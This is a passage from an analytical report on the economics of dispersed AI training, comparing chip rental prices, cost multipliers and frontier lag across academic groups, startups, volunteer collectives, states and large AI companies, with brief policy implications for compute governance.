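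Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model, QwQ-32B. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated answers, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. The ratio was this high partly because the system discarded any group of answers that all scored the same, because the model could not learn from them. About 80% of the compute therefore needed little communication between machines. Each machine generating answers still needed enough memory to run a 32-billion-parameter model, but far less than it would need to train one.

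The benefit to the model is less clear. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, the model it was meant to improve. They say the cause could be dispersal or a more general flaw in this kind of training. At the end of 2025, INTELLECT-2 was still the largest dispersed reinforcement-learning run that Epoch AI knew of. By then, Prime Intellect had trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

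### The distance from the frontier

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest pre-training run over the internet so far. Pluralis-8B came later but used only about a sixteenth of its compute. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model that it says it trained in July 2025 over 1-gigabit-per-second links. It bases the claim on the number of parameters, which does not measure the size of a run. The model would have needed to train on about 750 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute. In March 2026 the company began retraining it in public and promised to release the finished model and its test results, which would make the claim easier to check.

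When Epoch AI reported a thousandfold gap to the frontier at the end of 2025, it was comparing internet runs of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP with xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of autumn 2026 use several thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Some of those runs may also be dispersed, but over much faster private links.

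The gap in speed is probably larger than Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI puts Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier datacentre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days instead of at least 91. The run averaged about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, which makes the datacentre nearly 5,000 times faster. The published figure may reflect the chips' rated speed rather than the work they did.

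Epoch AI also found that the compute used in dispersed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and calculated that these runs would match the frontier in five and a half years if both trends held. Growth has been slower recently. The compute of the largest run rose eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or a little under fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate the gap with the frontier would not shrink.

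## What the multiplier means in money and delay

A developer can absorb the cost multiplier by paying for more chip-hours or by getting the model later. With a hardware multiplier of 1.5, a dispersed run costs no more than a colocated one if its chips are at least a third cheaper, which was about the largest discount available on rented chips in late 2026. A multiplier of 3 requires a discount of two-thirds, which is reliably available only on chips that would otherwise stand idle. If the developer accepts a delay instead, a multiplier of 3 puts it between five months and a year behind, depending on how fast the field is moving.

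### The break-even discount

A dispersed run is cheaper when the hardware multiplier, k, times the ratio of dispersed to colocated chip-hour prices, p_d/p₀, is below 1, which means

$$1-\frac{p_d}{p_0} > 1-\frac{1}{k}$$

The left side is the discount on dispersed chips. It has to exceed 17% if k is 1.2, 33% at 1.5, 50% at 2, 67% at 3 and 92% at 12.

A colocated run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips that reach 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. At $3.92 an hour, a typical advertised price in November 2026, that comes to about $28 million. Without any discount, a multiplier of 1.5 adds $14 million and a multiplier of 3 adds $55 million. (The $10 million given earlier for a colocated run of this size was the price of buying chips that run for two years and use faster 8-bit arithmetic.)

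### Chip prices in late 2026

Old chips are expensive to rent for the work they do. The table combines median advertised rents from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) with rated speeds from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour | Rated speed (trillion operations a second) | Hourly rent per 1,000 trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2018) | $0.99 | 125 | $7.92 |
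| A100 (2020) | $1.94 | 312 | $6.22 |
| H100 | $3.92 | 989 | $3.96 |
| B200 | $7.99 | 2,250 | $3.55 |

The older A100 costs half as much per hour as an H100 but 57% more per operation. H100 rents rose by 35% during 2026, and A100 rents rose too, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

The price of the same chip also varies widely between sellers. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of an AI system for astronomers, lists H100s in September 2026 at $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist cloud companies and $7 to $11 from Amazon and Microsoft. Buyers can pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports the transaction price in its title for mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53.

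### Discounts on spare cloud capacity

Cloud companies rent out spare chips at a "spot" price and can take them back at short notice. Sarı compares spot and on-demand prices for the same chip at the same provider and finds a median discount of about 46% for recent chip models. *Spotlight* (2026) describes a system for training image models on spot chips. It uses June 2026 prices from Amazon, Google and Microsoft of $2.87 for a spot H100 and $10.08 for a standard one, a 72% discount.

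How far these discounts go depends on what the developer would otherwise pay for a colocated run.

| Cheaper chips | Compared with | Discount | Highest multiplier that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, recent models | On-demand price at the same provider | 46% | 1.9 |
| Spot H100 at $2.87 | Standard price in *Spotlight*, $10.08 | 72% | 3.5 |
| Spot H100 at $2.87 | Amazon's standard price in September, $6.88 | 58% | 2.4 |
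| Spot H100 at $2.87 | Median reserved price in November, $3.26 | 12% | 1.1 |

The last row is the fairest comparison for a long training run, because a developer who needs thousands of chips for months would reserve them rather than pay the large clouds' standard hourly rate. Cheaper spot chips may be available elsewhere. If the typical discount of 46% applies to the median H100 price, a spot H100 costs about $2.11 an hour. That is 35% below the reserved price, which is enough to offset a multiplier of 1.5.

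Large customers may pay even less than the reserved price. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX cut its rental rates for smaller clusters by 20 to 35%, bringing them closer to what its biggest clients already paid. A colocated run can get such bulk discounts at least as easily as a dispersed one, and probably more easily.

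The cheapest chips also tend to come in small, poorly connected machines. *RLBoost* (2025) lists a 2025 price of $1.76 an hour for a single spot H100 at Amazon, 79% less than one chip's share of the price of a standard eight-chip server. But the single chip had a network connection of 100 gigabits a second, compared with 3,200 for the server. That discount would offset a multiplier of 4.7, but a site with one chip is too small to hold a large model, so the multiplier would probably be higher.

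Spot chips are not always available to rent. *ShuntServe* (2026) reports that over six days in March 2026, in one Amazon region, enough H100s to run a 405-billion-parameter model were available only 29% of the time, and B200s were never available. A run that depended entirely on that source would take three and a half times as long. Combining many regions and providers would reduce the problem, and a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo can keep training when some machines become unavailable. Even so, spot prices don't include the work lost at each interruption.

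### Idle chips

Running chips that would otherwise sit idle costs their owner little more than the electricity. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws perhaps 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is over 95% below the market rent, so such chips could break even with rented ones at a multiplier of 20 or more.

Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in the world at the end of 2025 and thought a significant fraction might be idle for long periods. Later evidence suggests that owners have few idle chips to spare. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. Nvidia said in November that cloud companies were using all the computing capacity it had supplied, according to *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* on the Chinese technology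 site IT之家. A rented chip can still stand idle at night, but its owner can usually sell those hours. When there is a buyer, using the chip costs the owner the rent it would have earned.

Subsidised or internal capacity falls between the two. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report from September 2026, lists an RTX 4090 graphics card at 1.92 yuan an hour on the open market and 1.2 yuan inside a university. That discount of about 38% offsets a multiplier of 1.6, although the university's price may be low because someone else pays part of the cost.

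### Buying second-hand

Second-hand prices look much better than rents. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 used V100s, which would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026 including servers and network. A new system with eight B200s cost $600,000. Per unit of rated speed, the old cluster was 96% cheaper.

Most of that advantage disappears in use. The team ran a finished 70-billion-parameter model on its cluster, which is easier than training one. A V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so the team spread the model over many chips, which slowed it down. The V100 cards cost 69% less than the B200 system for the same output. But they used so much electricity that, over three years at US prices, the total cost per million tokens (words and word pieces) was $0.26, against $0.18 for the new B200s.

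Used A100s were cheaper, at $0.07, but that figure covers only the cards, while the B200 price includes complete servers. Adding the cost of servers, at the ratio Rahman uses, reduces the saving to about 40%. That would offset a multiplier of 1.7 if training gave similar results, but the estimate leaves out the cost of running many sites.

### The cost of running many sites

The price of renting a chip includes the building, the electricity and the technicians. A developer who owns machines at many small sites has to pay for these directly, and each site has some costs that don't shrink with its size.

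The internet connection is rarely the largest of these. Sixteen H100s cost about $800,000 at the prices Rahman uses, including servers and other cluster equipment, and Rahman considers the price of an above-average connection negligible by comparison. Maintenance takes more organising. Rahman cites Meta's 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 34 sites with 16 chips each would have a failure about every four days between them, but any single site would have one only every 130 days. A full-time technician at each site would be wasteful, so technicians would have to travel between sites. If each failure stopped a site for three days, the run would lose only about 2% of its chip-hours.

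Suppose that space, local support and call-outs cost $50,000 per site per year, a figure invented to give an idea of the scale. This adds about 36 cents to each chip-hour, or 12% of a colocated price of $3. The required discount on the chips then rises by 12 percentage points, from 33% to 45% at a multiplier of 1.5 and from 67% to 79% at a multiplier of 3.

Old machines also need spares. Cao and colleagues kept 10% more chips than they needed. In a year they had 58 incidents, of which 50 needed only a reset and eight needed a replacement part. Machines in a single cluster can share spares, but a spare in one city cannot quickly replace a broken machine in another. Ten percent more hardware raises a multiplier of 1.5 to 1.65. With the site costs above, the required discount becomes 51%, more than the 40% saving on used A100s.

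Projects that use other people's machines avoid most of these bills but have to reward the contributors. Someone who can rent out an RTX 4090 for $0.48 an hour, the median price in Sarı's index, has little reason to accept less, apart from enthusiasm for the project or hope that a digital token will rise in value. A project that pays everyone in a run like Covenant-72B buys 44% more work than it uses. If it pays only those it selects, contributors bear the risk of rejection and will probably want a higher rate. In both cases, if the hardware multiplier counts all submitted work, it already includes the cost of unused work, and adding that cost again as a reward would count it twice.

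### Savings on power and construction

Dispersal can save the largest developers money and time that are not reflected in a price per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites, each next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Connecting the sites would take 4,800 kilometres of fibre, which would cost about $290 million to lay, and the switches would cost another $120 million. Together, these costs are less than 1% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building the datacentres. The servers would cost an additional $150 billion.

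The sites in this example exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, so there is no learning penalty. Epoch AI calculates that the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Other drawbacks are harder to express in money, including more points of failure, permits in several states and the need for skilled workers at every site.

In return, the developer does not need to find 10 gigawatts in one place. Applications to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process, and larger ones take longer. Sites of 300 to 800 megawatts also exceed that size, so dispersal helps only if these sites can use spare capacity sooner. Epoch AI cites an estimate that US grids could supply another 76 gigawatts to datacentres that agreed to reduce their demand for 22 hours a year. Companies can also generate their own power for a while, as xAI did at its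 first large datacentre. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt and to disperse runs of more than 10 gigawatts.

If a colocated run takes T days, the multiplier is k, and the developer would have to wait w days for the site, dispersal produces a model sooner whenever (k − 1)T is less than w. With a 100-day run and a multiplier of 3, dispersal is faster if the wait would be more than 200 days, or about seven months.

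### How long a run can usefully last

With a fixed number of chips, a multiplier of k makes a run last k times as long, so a three-month run takes nine months at a multiplier of 3. Chips and training methods improve in the meantime, so a run that starts later can overtake one that takes too long.

Rahman calculates the limit with a formula from Epoch AI. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by how much the training method gets out of each. Suppose that the effective compute a developer can use per day grows at a continuous rate G, and that each run keeps the chips and methods it started with. A run that starts L years before a fixed deadline then achieves an amount proportional to

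$$L\,e^{-GL}$$

A longer run has more time, which is the first factor, but starts with worse chips and methods, which is the second. The product is largest when L is 1/G, so

$$L_{\text{best}}=\frac{1}{\ln g_H+\ln g_S+\ln g_I}$$

Here g_H is the yearly improvement in chips for the same money, g_S is the yearly improvement in training methods, and g_I is the yearly growth in spending. Rahman uses factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which give a delay of 4.5 months.

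The loss from going over the limit is small at first. A nine-month run reaches 74% of the effective compute that a 4.5-month run ending on the same date would reach. A two-year run reaches only 7%.

The limit also assumes that the developer's budget grows as fast as the industry's. If the budget stays the same, the developer gains only better chips and methods by waiting, and the limit becomes 8.5 months. If the developer keeps the same chips, it gains only better methods, and the limit becomes about 11 months. A small project can therefore sensibly train for longer than a leading company. Techniques that let new machines join partway through would extend the limit a little further, because the run could use better chips.

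### The lag behind a moving frontier

The developer can instead finish on time with a weaker model. With the same hardware and a multiplier of k, the run achieves 1/k of the effective compute of a colocated run. If the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, it passed that level t years ago, where gᵗ = k. The lag in years is therefore

$$t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

The right value of g depends on which improvements are counted. With better training methods alone, g is about 3. Adding cheaper chips raises it to about 4, the relevant figure for a developer on a fixed budget who wants to know when it can match today's frontier. Spending also rises at the frontier, so g there is 1.37 × 3 × 3.5, or about 14. Cheaper chips and higher spending together multiply training compute by 4.8 a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth at the frontier. The table gives the lag in months.

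| Multiplier | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 12 | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| 38 | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The rate at which training methods improve is the least certain part of g. Rahman's factor of 3 comes from a study published in 2024, before many current methods existed. The price of using AI models has been falling faster. IT之家 quotes Nvidia as saying that prices per token fell by almost 60% between May and November 2026, or about sixfold a year if that continued. This is only weak evidence about training, because it concerns the price of running models, which also reflects competition and better chips. If methods improved sixfold a year, the best run length would fall from 4.5 to 3.6 months, and the frontier's g would be about 29. A higher g shortens the lag in months, but the dispersed developer still has only 1/k of the effective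 compute.

A longer run and a weaker model are alternatives, so their delays should not be added. If a colocated run takes 100 days and the multiplier is 3, training to the same quality would finish 200 days late, or about six and a half months. Stopping after 100 days would give a model five months behind a frontier that grows 14-fold a year, so the weaker model would be closer to the frontier. If the frontier grew only threefold a year, the longer run would be better.

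If the multiplier stays the same and the dispersed developer benefits from the same improvements in chips and methods as everyone else, its effective compute grows by the same factor each year as theirs. It therefore reaches every level of capability eventually, about the same number of months late each time.

The lag grows if the multiplier rises with the size of the run. In Rahman's estimates for small sites with links of 100 megabits a second, the hardware multiplier is 3 for a developer with $31 million of equipment and 38 for one with $3.8 billion. At g = 14, the lags are 5 and 16 months. The second developer has about 120 times as much hardware, a difference that takes three years to cover at fivefold growth a year. A developer who kept adding sites of the same kind would therefore fall about four months further behind each year. Larger sites and faster links would slow or stop the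 growth of the lag. For the 23 large sites in Epoch AI's example, which take at most 5% longer than a single cluster, the lag is about a week.

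## Which actors can pay the extra cost

The extra cost of a dispersed run is highest for developers with mid-sized budgets who want a large run but have only small sites with slow connections. Many of them could rent a single cluster instead. University groups seldom pay the extra cost, because the runs they can afford fit on one machine. The largest cloud companies pay a few percent at most, because they own large sites and can lay fibre between them. Collectives that use idle chips and states that cannot get enough chips in one place have the best reason to pay.

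### Budgets and chips in five tiers

The cost of a dispersed run to a developer depends on its budget, its access to chips and the links between its sites. Developers fall into five rough tiers by these measures.

Individuals and academic groups have little money and mostly use shared machines. In Britain, Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists grants of up to 10,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) over three months. A larger government scheme gives each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, from a total of up to 8 million. Both schemes use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,450 chips. At the typical H100 rent of $3.92 an hour, 10,000 hours would cost about $39,000 and 1.4 million hours about $5.5 million. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), the shared clusters of leading American universities typically have a few hundred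 to a few thousand computing nodes, and universities have considerably fewer resources than national laboratories and industry.

Startups and wealthy individuals can spend between a few hundred thousand and a few hundred million dollars. They rent most of their chips, and would normally have to connect separate sites over the ordinary internet. The European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, gives small firms up to 50,000 GPU-hours through its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* scheme. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture funding for decentralised training startups by mid-2025, including $50 million for Nous Research and $20 million for Prime Intellect. The French company Mistral is at the top of this tier, with a cluster of 13,800 GB300 chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) described the cluster as going live in July, but the State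 of AI Report's *Compute Index*, with data to 1 October, still classes it as "installing".

Open collectives pool their contributors' chips over links that range from household connections to a few gigabits a second. They have no fixed budget, so the best guide to their resources is the hardware they have assembled. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24 contributors took part in each round, each with at least eight B200s, or about 195 chips in total.

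Large AI and cloud companies own or lease sites of hundreds of megawatts and can connect them with private fibre. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 550,000 Blackwell chips in September 2026, according to a post by Elon Musk that the State of AI Report cites. Air Street Press counted 26 gigawatts of contracted capacity for OpenAI and 6 for Anthropic by July, though most of it did not exist yet.

States differ widely in the computing capacity they have or plan to build. JUPITER in Germany, the largest public machine in Europe, has 23,536 GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) mentions a £1 billion commitment to expand national computing capacity twentyfold in five years. EuroHPC JU (2026) describes planned "AI gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, and the US Department of Energy plans to install 110,000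 chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

### The largest run each tier can afford

The table converts these resources into training runs. It assumes that chips reach 40% of their rated 16-bit speed and that developers with their own clusters train for 100 days. At that speed, an H100 or GH200 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour and a Blackwell chip about 3.2 × 10¹⁸. A startup with $50 million can rent 12.8 million H100-hours, enough for 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column divides each run's FLOP by the hardware multiplier to give the size of the colocated run that would produce an equally good model.

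| Developer | Resources | Colocated run (FLOP) | Hardware multiplier | Dispersed run, in colocated equivalent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group, small grant | 10,000 chip-hours | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.1–1.7 | 0.8–1.3 × 10²² |
| Academic group, largest grant | 1.4 million chip-hours | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1–1.7 | 1.2–1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Startup that rents many small sites | $50 million | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.5–5 | 0.4–1.2 × 10²⁵ |
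| Startup as large as Mistral | 13,800 GB300s | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1–1.7 | 0.6–1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Collective like Covenant-72B | About 195 B200s for 91 days | 0.7–1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.8–4.3 | 3–4 × 10²³ |
| Collective as large as Folding@home | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.5–10 | 2–6 × 10²⁴ |
| Collective with as much equipment as Bitcoin | $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 to 38 or more | Under 8 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
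| State with a machine like JUPITER | 23,536 GH200s | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1–1.7 | 5–7 × 10²⁵ |
| Large AI company | 550,000 Blackwell chips | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.0–1.05 | 4.1–4.3 × 10²⁷ |

The cost multiplier of 1.1 to 1.7 applies to a few well-connected sites that can each hold the whole model. The low end combines a 6% learning penalty, measured with four replicas, with 5% more hardware to make up for idle time. The high end combines 20% more hardware with a 41% learning penalty, which the corrected Chinchilla law implies if the same small loss gap persists at 10²⁵ FLOP.

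A startup that rents many small sites pays more. The low figure for its cost multiplier is 1.5, because past internet runs lost about a third of their hardware time. For links of 100 megabits a second, Rahman's estimates imply a multiplier of just under 3 on this budget if the run lasts two years. Finishing in four and a half months takes more than five times as many chips at once, and therefore many more sites, which raises the implied multiplier to between 4 and 5.

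For Covenant-72B, the low figure multiplies its hardware penalty of about 1.5 by a learning penalty of 1.2. The high figure uses an assumed learning penalty of 1.5 and also treats the chips' low speed as a result of dispersal, although better software might have raised that speed without moving the chips. Dividing the run's total compute by the computing time of the chips whose updates it used gives about 21% of their rated speed. This is slightly below the 24% estimated from the batch size. The table's lower colocated figure uses this 21% instead of 40%.

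### Small runs that fit on one machine

With 10,000 GPU-hours, an academic group can train a compute-optimal model of 11 billion parameters on about 220 billion tokens. Training it takes about 175 gigabytes of memory, and one server with eight H100s has 640. That server would finish in 52 days, well within the grant's three months, so the group has nothing to gain from a second site.

As chips get faster, a single server can handle larger training runs. Training INTELLECT-1 took 42 days on up to 14 groups of eight H100s. One server with eight B200s could now do the same computation in about 96 days, at a rental cost of about $150,000.

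The largest British grant provides about four times the compute used for Covenant-72B, the largest pre-training run over the internet so far. Spread over a year, the grant would use only 160 of Isambard-AI's chips. Few groups will get that much, because the total budget covers at most five such grants and the scheme is for scientific uses of AI, such as materials research and nuclear fusion. Even so, an academic group that wants to train a larger model will usually do better by applying for more time on one machine than by combining several.

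### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example shows why the extra cost is also so small for the largest companies. The 23 sites hold 3.7 million chips in 51,000 server racks. In 100 days, at 30% of their rated speed, the chips perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute of Grok 4. The sites exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, so the extra cost depends only on how much each exchange slows the run.

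Which actors can pay the extra cost depends on how long each training step lasts. Larger batches make steps longer and exchanges less frequent, but beyond a critical batch size, adding more text to each batch improves the model little. Extrapolating from smaller runs, Epoch AI estimates this size at 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would then take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

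The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Sending its gradients at 6 petabits a second takes about 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Even if no computing happens during this exchange, it makes each step less than 5% longer, which is why a 100-day run would take at most five extra days.

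The batch size is the weakest part of the estimate. DeepSeek v3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of the size assumed here. If the critical batch size were half of Epoch AI's figure, each step would take half as long, and the exchange would add about 9% instead of 5%.

A company could reduce the delay cheaply by buying more bandwidth. Laying the cable underground costs about $53,000 a kilometre, or $254 million in all, while the fibre itself costs only $6,700 a kilometre. Doubling the bandwidth requires twice as much fibre and twice as many switches but no second trench, so it adds about $150 million to the original network cost of $410 million. This is a small addition compared with the $240 billion cost of the datacentres and server racks in the example.

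The trench costs $254 million however many chips it connects. That is about a thousandth of the 10-gigawatt company's budget, but five times the budget of a startup with $50 million. The startup has to use the public internet, exchange updates rarely and accept a learning penalty that the larger company avoids. Its sites are also too small to hold the largest models. The smallest site in Epoch AI's example has 300 megawatts and would cost about $7 billion at the same prices.

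### Who gains from combining sites

Combining sites makes a larger run possible only if

$$\frac{S_{\text{total}}}{S_{\text{largest}}} > k$$

where S_total is the computing speed of all the sites together, S_largest is the speed of the largest one, and k is the hardware multiplier. In Epoch AI's example, the largest site has about 800 megawatts of the 10 gigawatts, so the left side is 12.5 and k is at most 1.05. The company can train a run about 12 times as large as its best site could in the same time.

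A startup with 34 equal small sites and a multiplier of 3 can do a training run about 11 times as large as one site could support. This is a big gain if it already owns the sites and cannot sell them. If it instead has the money and can choose where to spend it, a single cluster with the same number of chips would be three times as productive.

The penalty can also determine whether a developer reaches a threshold. In a single cluster, $50 million is enough to train a model as good as one from a compute-optimal run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but on dispersed hardware it is enough only if the multiplier is below about 1.8.

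### Ability to pay and reasons to pay

Most developers in the middle do not need to make this choice. $50 million rents about 5,300 H100s for 100 days. The State of AI Report lists larger clusters at several companies that rent out computing, including 10,000 GB300s at Lambda and 24,000 H100s at Voltage Park. The Indian startup Sarvam rents 4,096 H100s from Yotta. Even Prime Intellect, which pioneered training over the internet, used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3.

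If the startups that work on decentralised training had spent all $145 million of their funding on renting compute at late-2026 prices, they could also have done a colocated training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 110 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. They also have to pay staff, so spending it all on compute was never realistic, but the comparison shows that they chose dispersal for reasons other than price.

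One such reason is that many of these projects want to create models that belong to their contributors, and some contributors will accept a higher cost for that. Another is access to private data. Kryś and colleagues point out that companies and individuals hold far more text, recordings and sensor data than developers can get from public sources, and that many will not hand it over. Dispersed training could use this data where it is. The cost multiplier doesn't include this benefit because it compares runs on the same data.

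A startup may also be unable to find a large cluster, as during the shortage SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026. If only a few small clusters are free, a dispersed run now may be better than a colocated run much later.

Large companies spread training across sites mainly to get more power. According to Epoch AI, electricity companies hesitate to sign very large contracts because AI demand could fall or the customer could go bankrupt, leaving the electricity company with expensive new lines and no buyer. Several smaller contracts in different regions are less risky. Long-distance power lines in the United States also carry at most 6 to 7 gigawatts. Companies still prefer one large site where they can get one, because it is simpler to run and a future training method might need more communication than separate sites can support.

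### How large a collective could become

Collectives can use hardware that would otherwise sit idle, which is cheap enough to offset even a multiplier of 20. They are limited by how many idle chips they can attract.

Supporters of collectives argue that collectives have a lasting cost advantage. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, claims that building maintenance and cooling make up about half of a datacentre's total cost, and that home devices avoid both. Even if that were true, halving the cost would offset a multiplier of only 2, and a large volunteer network's multiplier would probably be higher. A graphics card at home also heats the room, and households often pay more for electricity than datacentres do. The article says that Pluralis trained its 8-billion-parameter model on "thousands" of chips, but the company's paper describes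 about 60 contributors' cards at a time, plus 44 machines that Pluralis provided.

The actual cost of such projects is hard to check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that projects do not usually report their total spending on computing and communication. It recommends a standard way to compare the full cost of centralised and decentralised training in dollars.

Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how far collectives could grow. One is Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulates the movement of proteins for medical research. In 2020 it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined and about 40 times the average speed of Covenant-72B's training run. A 100-day run at Folding@home's 2020 speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 or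 Llama 3.

The comparison may understate or overstate what volunteers could provide. Kryś and colleagues calculate that about 280,000 graphics cards did 94% of Folding@home's work, but warn against applying the figure directly to AI, because training is a different kind of computation. Each card performed only about 8 trillion operations a second. Recent gaming cards are more than ten times as fast at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training, so the same number of volunteers could now provide much more computing power. But Epoch AI's 100-day figure assumes that the network always runs at its peak speed and that training loses no efficiency. At 40% of that speed, the total would be 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

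Volunteers would also face a large penalty. Pluralis-8B had a hardware penalty of 1.6 before any learning penalty. For the learning penalty, the best new optimisers needed at least 2.2 times as much compute with 96 replicas, and Epoch AI's extrapolation gives a factor of 6 for 10,000 replicas. Multiplying the hardware and learning penalties gives a total of about 3.5 to 10. A network of Folding@home's size would then produce a model as good as one from a colocated run of 2 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Isambard-AI could perform almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 100 days at 40% of its rated speed.

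The upper estimate comes from Bitcoin, where people run computers in return for digital money. Epoch AI multiplies the network's speed by the price the mining company IREN pays per unit of speed, and estimates that the equipment costs about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, so the figure only indicates how much investment a network with valuable rewards can attract.

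How much of this compute would be useful depends on the size of the sites. If the owners ran a few very large sites with good links, the multiplier might be close to 1.1. If they ran thousands of small ones, the multiplier would probably be higher than 38, the figure Rahman's estimates imply for a much smaller investment, and the run would then be equivalent to less than 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Owners of very large sites can also sell their compute to cloud companies, so a project that pays rewards would have to match what those companies pay. IREN, for example, has ordered more than 50,000 B300 chips and has a $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing capacity.

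Epoch AI concludes from these two networks that collectives could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Colossus 2 alone could already perform more operations in 100 days than Epoch AI's Bitcoin-sized site.

### States with too few chips

A government can usually find the money for a large run, but if export controls or a shortage prevent it from buying more chips, it is limited to the chips it already has. A startup can offset a multiplier of 1.5 with a one-third discount, but a discount doesn't help a state that has no chips to buy. Each dispersed run wastes a third of the computing its chips do, so the state can either train for 150 days instead of 100 or accept a weaker model.

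Such a state may nevertheless gain by combining machines. In the State of AI Report's list, the five largest public machines in the European Union are JUPITER, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain, Jean Zay in France and Arrhenius in Sweden. Their combined rated speed equals that of about 35,000 H100s, or 1.5 times JUPITER's. A joint run would be larger than one on JUPITER alone only if the multiplier were below 1.5. At a multiplier of 1.1, it would be 37% larger.

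Including Alps in Switzerland and Isambard-AI in Britain would raise the total to 2.2 times JUPITER's speed. The joint run would then be 1.3 to 2 times as large as one on JUPITER alone. But scientific work on all seven machines would have to stop for 100 days. A single planned gigafactory would have at least 1.6 times as many processors as all seven machines together, so building one would remove most of the reason to combine them.

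Most chips in a country usually belong to companies. South Korea has announced 260,000 chips, but the government's share is at most 50,000, starting with 13,000. The rest are for Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. If the government could use all 260,000, it would have about five times as many chips as its own share, enough to make up for any multiplier below 5. The companies would lose the use of chips they bought for their own work, and the multiplier does not include that loss.

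For the same reason, low-communication training does not make export controls pointless. Kryś and colleagues argue that the new methods change how developers can use chips but not how many they need. Once the penalties are included, a dispersed run needs more chips than a colocated one. Limits on chip supply are therefore a greater obstacle for a country that has to disperse its runs than for one that can build a large cluster.

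### Cost as a deterrent and as a barrier

The same figures support two views of what the extra cost means for policy. On the first view, the cost keeps most large runs in large clusters, where governments can find and regulate them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue similarly in Transformer that only a few technology giants and cloud providers could afford to build many small datacentres. Kryś and colleagues expect the large companies to keep their lead because they can also adopt any improvement in dispersed training.

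Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts potential attackers of AI chips' built-in security features into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. The paper argues that these features can deter the first two groups without being unbreakable, as long as breaking the rules costs more than obeying them.

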